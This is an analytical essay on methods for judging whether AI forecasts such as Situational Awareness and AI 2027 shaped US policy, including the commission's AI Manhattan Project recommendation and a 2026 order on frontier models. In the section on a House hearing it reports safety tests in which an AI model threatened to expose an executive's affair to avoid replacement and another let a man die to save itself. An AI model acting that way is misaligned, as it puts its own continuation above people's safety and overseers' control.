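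Under Bayes' rule, a clue has the same weight whether the researcher predicted it or found it by chance. Writing predictions down in advance still helps, because people who already know the answer are bad at judging how surprising it would have been. The same bias makes it important to test rival explanations as hard as the favored one, though not necessarily for as long, since a single dated document can rule some out.

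Case selection is the most serious problem in judging how often forecasts matter. Researchers study *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 because people already believe they were influential. Even if tracing confirmed that belief in every famous case, it wouldn't show that a typical forecast changes anything. Bennett and Checkel reply that process tracing can explain a single case convincingly without any comparison, which is true but doesn't establish how often forecasts matter. They also recommend looking at moments when an institution could have changed course and did not.

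For forecasts, that would mean tracing some that seem to have had no effect, for instance by following every major AI forecast published in a given year, whether or not anyone credits it with a policy. This would also help with the famous cases by replacing some of the guesswork in the likelihood ratios. For example, an aide's email recommending a forecast to a senator who then acted would be no evidence that the forecast mattered if aides to senators who did nothing sent the same kind of email just as often.

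## Situational Awareness and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, advised lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on China but does not have to follow its advice. The commission listed the proposal first among the ten recommendations it considered most important. Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a government AGI project, five months earlier, so his essays may have prompted the recommendation.

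For Situational Awareness to have influenced the commission's recommendation, someone at the commission must have read the essays, or heard their argument from someone who had, before the commissioners settled their text. The argument must then have led that person to propose an AGI project or helped persuade the others. Aschenbrenner published the essays on 4 June, and the commission described its report as current to 11 October, so this would have had to happen within about four months.

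### What Aschenbrenner argued

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of superintelligence whatever anyone advised, because no state would leave such a weapon to a startup. He described this main claim as a prediction, not a proposal, though he also thought the government should take charge.

Aschenbrenner considered security a sufficient reason by itself for a government project, because a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models. He also did not want a chief executive to command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world, since laws, courts and long-standing custom already restrain generals. And he expected competing companies to rush through the dangerous period when AI was rapidly improving itself, whereas a single project with a clear lead could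 delay a training run for safety.

He thought the government could do this without outright nationalization, by dealing with AI companies much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defense contracts could perhaps bring the AI labs and the big cloud providers into a joint venture. The labs would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

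Aschenbrenner expected leaps in AI's abilities and "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as a system hacking critical infrastructure, to persuade Washington. He makes the same point in his history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to the president in 1939, and officials responded by forming a committee. Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after experimental results had convinced most of the scientists. If *Situational Awareness* led to the commission's recommendation, it won official attention but very little money, much as Einstein's letter did at first.

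Critics doubted that the bomb was the right comparison. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies never needed such a project. If AGI turns out to be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies it. Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* objects instead to racing for superintelligence. It argues that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia might attack before the United States could get it.

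### What the commission asked for

The commission recommended two steps to Congress. The first was to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and fund those contracts. The second was to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top level in the system that determines whose orders a supplier must fill first. The policy analyst Dean Ball explained in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, though it would not allow officials to seize private property.

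| | Aschenbrenner | The commission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence under government control, ahead of China | AGI, with the United States in the lead |
| Timing | Government steps in by 2027 or 2028, ideally sooner | Congress should start now |
| Companies | Contracts or a joint venture, and a merger of the labs | Multiyear contracts, no merger |
| Resources | Trillions of dollars and every available chip | Funding of no stated amount, and a DX rating |
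| Security against theft | Vetting, monitoring and a secure site | Nothing |
| Safety | A main reason for the project | Nothing |
| Allies | A democratic coalition, and a deal for everyone else | Nothing |

Both proposals use the Manhattan Project analogy, aim for AGI, and would pay AI and cloud companies through contracts. But the recommendation leaves out security, which Aschenbrenner thought was a sufficient argument by itself. Its drafters may have read his chapter and left security out because they were interested only in the race to AGI, or they may never have read it and only heard that people in San Francisco were talking about a Manhattan Project for AGI.

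The commission's definition of AGI may be another clue to where the idea came from. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half roughly describes AGI and the second half superintelligence. Aschenbrenner kept the two separate, expecting superintelligence to follow shortly after AGI. The commission gave no source for its definition. Ball quoted it with "usurp" in place of "surpass", so if he copied it accurately, somebody corrected the text later. The mistake is unusual enough that an earlier memo or speech containing it would be a strong lead to the drafter's source. The phrase does not come from Aschenbrenner's chapter on the project.

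The recommendation doesn't cite the essays, but this is no evidence against their influence. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on AI, gives no sources for any of its recommendations, and its endnotes begin only after them.

### Where the idea entered the report

Ball thought the recommendation read "like an insertion". As far as he could tell, the terms AGI and Manhattan Project appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though it has a detailed section on AI competition. He guessed that some commissioners had included the recommendation to see how the public would react. He may be wrong about the motive, but the proposal does not seem to have come from the report's research.

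The hearing behind the chapter supports this. The commission held *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) on 1 February, four months before the essays appeared. The witnesses came from think tanks, a law firm, security and defense-data companies and a biotechnology commission, and none came from a leading AI lab. Commissioner Jacob Helberg said in his opening remarks that "technology dominance should be our north star". He called AI a factory for intelligence and warned that parity with China meant the West was losing. But the specific action he demanded was to force TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or to ban it, and he did not mention AGI.

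The commission was therefore on record as wanting to beat China well before Aschenbrenner published. Between February and October, it changed what it wanted to beat China at, and any explanation of its recommendation has to account for that change.

The essays could certainly have influenced it. By late June, Axios had reported Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would be America's most important national defense project. On 2 August, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The critique appeared in Lawfare, which many national-security lawyers read. A commissioner interested in AI and China could easily have come across Aschenbrenner's argument that summer without reading the essays.

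Ivanka Trump's post about *Situational Awareness* is weaker evidence of the essays' influence on the commission than its fame suggests. She shared them on social media around September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, and Goldman (2025) wrote in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that she had praised them. Her post shows that the essays had reached Donald Trump's family before he returned to the presidency. But she was not on the commission, and she posted at most a few weeks before the report's cutoff date. The post is a better lead for studying what the Trump administration did later.

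Trump's allies were already using the analogy by then. In mid-July, *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (The Washington Post, 2024) described a draft executive order that would launch a series of such projects to develop military technology. The Benton Institute's summary of the article adds that the draft had a section titled "Make America First in AI". The draft also provided for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models. The drafters may have read the essays, which had been out for six weeks. But they more likely borrowed a common phrase in American politics, since they wanted several projects for military technology, while Aschenbrenner predicted a single one for AGI.

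### What the commissioners said

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios, after Trump had returned to office, that he had proposed the idea. He recalled telling his colleagues, "when I put this idea on the table", that they should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it had pulled ahead. He also said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first.

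Kuiken is not on the list of commissioners printed with the February hearing, but he is on the list in the November report. His arrival is a simple explanation for why the commission began to talk about AGI, but a researcher would still want to know when he first made the proposal and what he had been reading. If he circulated it before June, the essays could not have given him the idea, though they might still have made his colleagues more receptive.

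His account also makes one match between the two proposals, the use of contracts with AI companies, weaker evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence. When asked how the project would work, he said it would have to use such contracts because the country had carried out the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program that way. Someone who started with that analogy could have arrived at contracts independently of Aschenbrenner.

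Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair by the time of the interview, said he would worry more about the United States being "asleep at the switch" than about a lack of regulation. Aschenbrenner had written that the country would seem "asleep at the wheel" before the government suddenly acted. Both phrases are clichés, so their similarity is weak evidence of influence. By matching phrases in this way, one could also trace Kuiken's term for the AGI project, a "strategic North Star", to Helberg's speech in February.

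Helberg gave his reasons to Reuters when the report came out. He said that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

None of the three mentioned *Situational Awareness* in these remarks, which is weak evidence against the claim. Kuiken was describing the moment he proposed the idea, so he might have named a source. But nobody in the Axios interview asked him where he got the idea, Axios edited and condensed the conversation, and a commissioner had little to gain by crediting a young man whom OpenAI had recently fired.

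### Other explanations

Competition with China explains why the commissioners wanted the United States to win a race, but not why they picked AGI. Congress had been asking the commission about China since 2000, and the commissioners could have responded to their fears by recommending more export controls, as they did elsewhere in the same report. China hawks had also worried about AI for years without recommending a crash program to build AGI.

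The commissioners' ties to industry would explain the target better. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and the recommendation would send public money to AI companies. When Reuters asked about the recommendation, he suggested faster permits for data centers as an example of how the government could help. But Kuiken said he had proposed the idea himself, and all twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. This explanation will remain a suspicion unless someone finds a company's draft language or a record of its lobbying.

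Reuters noted that OpenAI had called for more government funding of AI in a blueprint released the week before the commission's report. But the commission described its text as current to 11 October, about a month before the blueprint came out. Unless the commissioners added the recommendation at the last minute, the published blueprint could not have prompted it and so fails a hoop test. OpenAI could still have made the same case to them privately.

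The most serious challenge to crediting Aschenbrenner is that the Manhattan Project analogy was already in circulation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the AI security company Gladstone AI, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "for years", and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays. Kuiken could therefore have heard the idea from almost anyone in the AI industry, but before the essays came out in June 2024, he would probably have had to talk to someone in the industry to hear it.

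These explanations can all be partly true. The commissioners may have feared China before joining the commission, heard from company executives that AGI was coming, and taken the Manhattan Project analogy from an essay that was widely discussed that summer.

### The evidence about China

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission's case on the day the report appeared. He found that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it, and that nothing in its 793 pages supported Helberg's statement that China was racing too. The commission's own chapter on technology is much milder. It says China has made rapid progress in AI but is having "mixed success" across key aspects of the competition. According to the chapter, the United States leads in models and total computing power, and shares an advantage in advanced chips with like-minded countries.

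Lovely judged China's intentions by its 2017 national AI plan, which set a goal of leading the world by 2030 with an industry worth a trillion yuan. He saw these as ordinary industrial ambitions, far short of a bid for superintelligence. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. Lovely also noted that the commission made technical mistakes, referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calling OpenAI, a company, a "closed model".

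The mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text, but they aren't evidence of whether China is racing. The 2017 plan isn't strong evidence either, since Chinese leaders could have changed their aims after ChatGPT without announcing it. When a reader raised this, Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find any evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence against one. That depends on whether the commission would have published what it found. It received classified briefings and could put what it learned from them in a classified annex, so the lack of evidence in the public report is less telling than it would be in an ordinary study.

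Kuiken wanted the United States to prepare for a surprise, so his argument does not rely on evidence that China was racing. Preparing for surprise is reasonable for a defense planner, but the same reasoning would equally justify a crash program in quantum computing or biotechnology, and Congress cannot use it to decide how much to spend on AGI.

If Lovely is right that the commission's own research gave it little reason to think China was racing to AGI, then the belief came from somewhere else. That makes an outside source such as the essays more plausible, but Helberg's words do not match them well. Helberg said that China was already racing, while Aschenbrenner, in his chapter on the project, expected China to have launched a formidable AGI effort by the time Washington took AGI seriously, a few years later.

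### How strong the case is

Sorted by type of test, the clues are mostly weak.

| Clue | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The essays came out before the commission finished its report | Hoop | The claim passes, as would a claim about anything else published by that summer |
| Someone at the commission knew the essays' argument in time | Hoop | Likely given the press coverage, but unproven |
| Both proposals combine AGI, the Manhattan Project and contracts with AI and cloud companies | Straw in the wind | Favors the essays, by how much depends on how common the combination was |
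| The commission left out security and safety, and blurred AGI with superintelligence | Straw in the wind | Counts against close use of the chapter |
| Commissioners explained their reasons without mentioning the essays | Straw in the wind | Counts slightly against |

Nothing the commissioners told Axios or Reuters comes close to proving that the Situational Awareness essays influenced their recommendation for an AI Manhattan Project. An email from Kuiken attaching the essays to a first draft of the recommendation would prove it.

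Reasonable readers can disagree about what this table shows. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that two readers start with even odds on whether the essays helped to produce the recommendation or the commissioners would have reached it by the same route without them. Both give the particular combination of AGI, Manhattan Project and contracts a 60% chance if the essays helped. The first reader believes that hardly anyone outside the AI industry was thinking in these terms before June, so she gives the combination a 10% chance if the essays didn't help, for a likelihood ratio of 6. She also thinks that a commissioner who had been influenced would almost never say so, so she gives his silence a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Her odds come to 1 × 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, or a probability of about 84% that the essays helped.

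The second reader thinks the idea was already widespread and gives the combination a 40% chance without the essays, for a ratio of 1.5. He also thinks Kuiken would have had an even chance of mentioning *Situational Awareness* if it had inspired him, so the lack of a mention has a ratio of 0.5. His odds are 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The two readers' estimates differ mostly because they disagree about how common the idea was. They could narrow the gap by searching speeches, think-tank papers and congressional testimony from before June 2024 for proposals of a government AGI project.

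The first reader seems closer to the truth about how the idea spread. The draft order from Trump's allies shows that the Manhattan Project analogy was common, but the order concerned military technology in general. Gladstone's account suggests that the version aimed at superintelligence had mostly stayed in Silicon Valley until the essays appeared. *Situational Awareness* is therefore somewhat more likely than not to have contributed, probably by making the idea familiar to people who already wanted to beat China rather than through direct use of its text.

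The essays' contribution to the recommendation does not show that it depended on them. AI companies were widely saying that AGI was coming, the commission publishes a report every year, and Kuiken had joined it with a proposal he was willing to defend. Without the essays, the commission might well have made a similar recommendation in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with its R1 model, in which case Aschenbrenner sped up the recommendation by about a year.

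### The analogy after 2024

Others soon cited the recommendation in their own arguments. Gladstone described it as the high point of "growing calls" for the government to help secure AI research. It also restored the security argument that the commission had left out, warning that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Gladstone's staff had by then spent a year studying how to build and protect a national superintelligence project, so they must have started at about the time the essays appeared, and possibly before. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also cites the commission as an example of how the US government might come to seek more control over AI, but notes that the government had played little part so far.

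Two of the three documents refer back to the third, a recommendation that began as one commissioner's proposal and that Congress had not acted on. Together, they are little better evidence of what the government wanted than that recommendation alone. A reader who saw all three might still conclude that official support for an AGI project was building.

A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the administration called a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*. The order directs the Energy Department and the national laboratories to work with technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries, Beaumont (2025) reported for the Associated Press. It treats AI as a research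 tool, whereas the commission had wanted the government to acquire AGI.

The Genesis Mission also has more obvious sources than the essays. The administration's AI Action Plan, released that summer, had already promised to build the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI. The Energy Department inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge from the original Manhattan Project, so its officials could easily have made the comparison without Aschenbrenner. Trump's allies had begun drafting an order about "Manhattan Projects" before the commission reported. Ivanka Trump's post makes it possible that the essays played some part, but it does not show that anyone who wrote the order had them in mind.

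The government project Aschenbrenner described had mostly not happened by the spring of 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essays against events up to 21 May and found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true or were on track, but the political ones had fared badly. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had loosened export controls. The government also had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. That law underlies the priority system that includes DX ratings, so the commission's second specific request had apparently not been met either. Dubach called his political verdict provisional, since some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028 or later.

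Washington did move closer to the AI companies in other ways. In June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier AI models and early government access to them. Senior officials had reportedly also discussed taking equity stakes in the largest AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of giving up shares voluntarily. If the government owned part of OpenAI and tested its models before release, the arrangement would be a little closer to the partnership Aschenbrenner predicted, but it would still lack the merged labs, secure site and single chain of command.

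## Capability shocks as a rival explanation, and the case of AI 2027

Trump signed his June 2026 order on frontier AI models fourteen months after the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, and eight weeks after Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The vice president had read AI 2027, so it may have influenced the order. But officials may have been responding to what Mythos could do, in which case they would have acted the same way if nobody had written the scenario.

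### Confounding and interaction

Mythos was a capability shock, and a shock can affect forecasters, their readers and officials all at once.

```
              ┌─→ forecasters publish or revise ───?────┐
new AI model ─┼─→ readers find forecasts credible ─?────┼─→ officials act
              └─→ officials are alarmed ────────────────┘
```

Forecasters revise their dates when a new AI model surprises them. Readers who dismissed a forecast in the spring may believe it in the autumn if a model has since done what the forecast described. The same model can also frighten officials who have never heard of the forecast. The dispute is over whether the forecast added anything. Even if it added nothing, an observer would see forecasters shortening their timelines, more people quoting them and governments acting, all within a few months. The new model would be a confounder, because it would have caused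 both the attention to the forecast and the governments' decisions.

A forecast can also matter only because a shock makes people remember or reread it. Statisticians call this an interaction. The invented figures below are the chances that an official proposes a new AI rule within a year.

| | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Has not read the forecast | 5% | 30% |
| Has read the forecast | 5% | 50% |

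Without a shock, reading the forecast makes no difference, so a researcher who looked only at years without one would conclude that the forecast had no influence. With a shock, reading it adds 20 percentage points. This is counterfactual influence, even though it appears only with the new model. If the figure in the bottom right corner were 30%, the forecast would have no influence. But a careless researcher who compared readers after the shock with non-readers before it would still find a gap of 25 points and might credit the forecast with all of it.

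The forecast may also have helped officials notice the shock. An official who has read about AI hackers in the forecast may ask for a briefing on the next model, and the briefing then alarms him. A researcher who treats the briefing only as a rival explanation would miss that the forecast helped prompt it.

### Shocks and policy moves since 2022

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Shock |
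| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Shock |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement | Warning |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on safe and secure AI | Policy |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 | Shock |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Policy |
| 3 April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes AI 2027 | Forecast |
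| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview | Shock |
| April 2026 | Vance speaks to the heads of AI companies by phone | Policy |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on frontier models | Policy |
| June 2026 | The government puts export controls on two newer Anthropic models | Policy |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Shock |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI and chip companies sign the White House Accord | Policy |
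| 4 October 2026 | Trump names the head of a new Super Intelligence Force | Policy |
| After 3 November 2026 | Congress can take up any AI bills still pending after the elections | Undecided |

Several of these moves have more than one plausible cause. Biden's order came seven months after GPT-4 and five months after the extinction statement. It told federal agencies to protect Americans from the risks of AI, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The September accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, came after both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a global slowdown. Gizmodo reported that Trump then chose Jay Clayton to run the Super Intelligence Force.

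A shock also doesn't determine which way policy will move. DeepSeek's model mostly made American politicians want to develop AI faster, while Mythos made some of them want to check models before release. Politicians interpreted each new model based on what they already believed about AI or China, and forecasts are one possible source of those beliefs.

The undecided bills are useful because researchers can still predict their contents. A bill inspired by AI 2027 would probably deal with AI systems that companies use internally to build better AI. A bill prompted by the Hugging Face attack would more likely set rules for test environments and make companies liable for break-ins. A researcher who published these predictions before seeing the texts could not be fitting her explanation to the result.

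Researchers have five main ways to separate a forecast's influence from that of a capability shock. They can check the order of events, look for ideas found only in the forecast, compare people who read it with people who didn't, track a monthly count, or study what happened when forecasters changed their dates without a new model to explain the change.

### Dating Vance's phone call

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1, too soon for the model to have prompted him. The Hugging Face attack cannot have caused an order that Trump signed the month before. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, early enough to have influenced anything after that, but the same is true of every other AI forecast published by then, so dates alone cannot show which of them, if any, had an effect.

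The method is harder to apply to Vance, because reports disagree about when he spoke to the companies. The most detailed account is a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Amrith Ramkumar, Brian Schwartz and Natalie Andrews, which also ran in Mint as *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Citing people familiar with the matter, they wrote that Vance was alarmed on an April call with chief executives including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. He warned that models such as Mythos could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. A White House briefing before the call had helped prompt his concern.

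CNBC had earlier given a different date. According to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), CNBC reported that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned technology executives about AI security a week before the release, or around the end of March. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* put the call in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos. The lists of participants differ too. CNBC's included the heads of two cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Journal's included Musk. Either there were two calls or one of the dates is wrong.

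If Vance questioned the executives before 7 April, the public release cannot have prompted him, but a private briefing on Mythos could have, and that would also count as a capability shock. If he called them before anyone had briefed him, something else must have made him worry about AI and cyberattacks, and AI 2027, which he had read the previous spring, would be a good candidate. The date of the briefing would therefore be more useful than the date of the release for judging whether AI 2027 influenced him.

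### What the House committee cited

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. AI 2027 had been out for twelve weeks, and Vance had mentioned it to Douthat about five weeks earlier. If the scenario had become widely read in Congress, the hearing was a natural place to mention it.

A search of the full transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) finds no mention of AI 2027 or anyone who wrote it. Nor did anyone use the scenario's names for its fictional company and AI systems, which would have been close to conclusive evidence of its influence. Members and witnesses drew on many other sources. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and displayed a reported remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker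 before releasing AGI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and co-founder of Gladstone AI, cited a think-tank estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in a year. Seth Moulton quoted his own newspaper article on AI weapons. DeepSeek, which Beall called "our Sputnik moment", came up more than a dozen times.

The members also clearly remembered experiments on AI models, which are small capability shocks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which his company's Claude Opus 4 model, working at a fictional firm, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry. Krishnamoorthi brought up another experiment, in which an AI let a man die to save itself.

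A question from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the central idea of AI 2027. He said it was his understanding that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development and write their own rules, in ways people could not always control. Beall agreed that this was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". Clark said that if a system very occasionally tries to blackmail people, nobody would want it to design its own successor.

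Moran gave no source. He could have read AI 2027, but he could also have picked up the idea from Beall or Clark. Aschenbrenner had predicted automated AI research a year before the hearing, and people in AI companies had discussed it for longer. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its systems could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question is also close to the AI 2027 scenario, but she introduced it by referring to Beall's testimony.

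The committee did hear a timeline forecast. Clark said that powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, and he repeated the date when members asked how quickly they should act. He presented this as Anthropic's own expectation, so the members heard a date close to the one in AI 2027's title from a company building the technology. When tracing AI 2027's influence, a forecast from inside an AI laboratory is therefore as serious a rival explanation as a new model.

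The absence of AI 2027 from the transcript is stronger evidence against its influence if members usually name what they have read. They named a film and a newsletter, so they sometimes do, but politicians also pick up ideas from staff without knowing where the staff got them. Suppose there was a 60% chance that nobody would mention the scenario if it had shaped the committee's thinking, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.63, which is mild evidence against influence. The transcript also covers only what people said aloud, and a witness could have cited the scenario in written testimony. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* doesn't mention AI 2027 either, but it covers the same hearing, so it adds almost no evidence beyond the transcript.

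### Where the June order got its contents

The June 2026 order can be checked for distinctive ideas too. It asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Its other provisions include a clearinghouse for cybersecurity and better defenses for federal agencies, PPC Land (2026) reported. These provisions make sense as a response to Mythos. Someone worried about AI 2027 would be at least as interested in a model that a company never releases and uses to build the next one, which a review tied to release dates could easily miss.

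The Biden administration had already planned reviews of models before release, so officials did not need the scenario to think of them. PPC Land called the new order "a full circle, completed in 17 months". In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, King & Spalding lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) linked the order to the new interest in what frontier models could do in cyberattacks.

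Industry influence explains another part of the order's text. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him before the postponement, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a statement against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

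Mythos, an earlier government's plan and a lobbying campaign can thus explain what is known of the order without AI 2027. The forecast could still have had some influence, because a forecast can persuade officials that they must act while leaving the choice of action to whoever has a draft ready. Looking for a forecast's distinctive ideas in a policy will miss this kind of influence, and it will also mislead if a supposedly distinctive idea was already in circulation.

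### Comparing readers with other officials

If AI 2027 prepared officials for Mythos, those who had read it should have reacted faster or differently from those who hadn't. The ideal test would compare two similar congressional committees, only one of which had discussed the scenario. The AI Futures Project ran a wargame based on its work and invited people involved in AI policy to take part. Comparing participants with everyone else would be misleading, because people who sign up for an AI wargame are already interested in AI. But if more people applied than could play, the organisers could choose players by lot and later compare them with the applicants who weren't chosen.

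Nobody has published such a comparison, and the available evidence is much rougher. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders on the day Anthropic disclosed Mythos, to urge them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) described the meeting as urgent. Neither report suggests that either man had read AI 2027. If neither had, Mythos was enough to alarm a senior official without the forecast.

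Foreign reactions support the same conclusion. Financiers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank worried that hackers could use such models to get past traditional defenses. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the model a step up from earlier ones and that the European Union was in talks with Anthropic. Still, many of these people follow AI professionally and may have read the scenario too, so a careful comparison would first require finding out who had.

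Mythos did not alarm everyone. Mint quoted Sacks as saying that people were treating the model "like some existential threat", and that he did not think it was one as long as people used AI to strengthen their security. In September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, and he turned to the danger of losing to China. Sanger and Volz reported this exchange in the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, which also quoted a former official on colleagues' fear of getting ahead of the president. People inside one administration drew very different conclusions from the same events, so their earlier beliefs must have mattered. AI 2027 could have influenced some of them, but old loyalties and business interests could also explain the differences.

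### Counting before and after

With enough data, a researcher can use an *interrupted time series*. She counts something at regular intervals, works out the trend before an event and checks whether later counts depart from that trend. The following invented figures show how often members of a parliament mention losing control of AI. A forecast comes out at the start of month 7, and a capability shock follows at the start of month 10.

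| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

Mentions averaged 6.5 a month before the forecast and 20 afterwards, so its authors might claim an increase of 13.5. But mentions were already rising by one a month, and that trend alone would have raised the average to 12.5 in months 7 to 12, which accounts for 6 of the 13.5. In month 7 there were 13 mentions, when the trend alone would have given 10, so the forecast seems to have added 3. In month 10 there were 25, when the trend and the forecast together would have given 16, so the capability shock added 9. The shock affected only three of the six months, so it accounts for 4.5 of the average increase. The forecast accounts for the remaining 3, less than a quarter of the increase.

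Even this result may understate the forecast's influence, because some of the 9 mentions attributed to the shock may come from members who reacted more strongly after reading the forecast. One series cannot show whether this happened. But if the same shock added only 6 mentions a month in a neighbouring parliament where nobody read the forecast, and the two parliaments would otherwise have reacted alike, then the forecast helped to produce the other 3.

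AI 2027 suits this method better than most forecasts because a full year passed between its publication and Mythos. But it came out only ten weeks after DeepSeek's R1, and just after a new administration took office, so the trend before April 2025 is hard to establish. With real counts this small, two or three members who raise the topic often could produce a jump. The method also measures only talk, which may not lead to legislation.

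### When the forecasters changed their dates

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) traces the AI 2027 team's estimates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Those estimates have moved both earlier and later, which offers another test. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, so it is well informed but not a neutral judge of the scenario.

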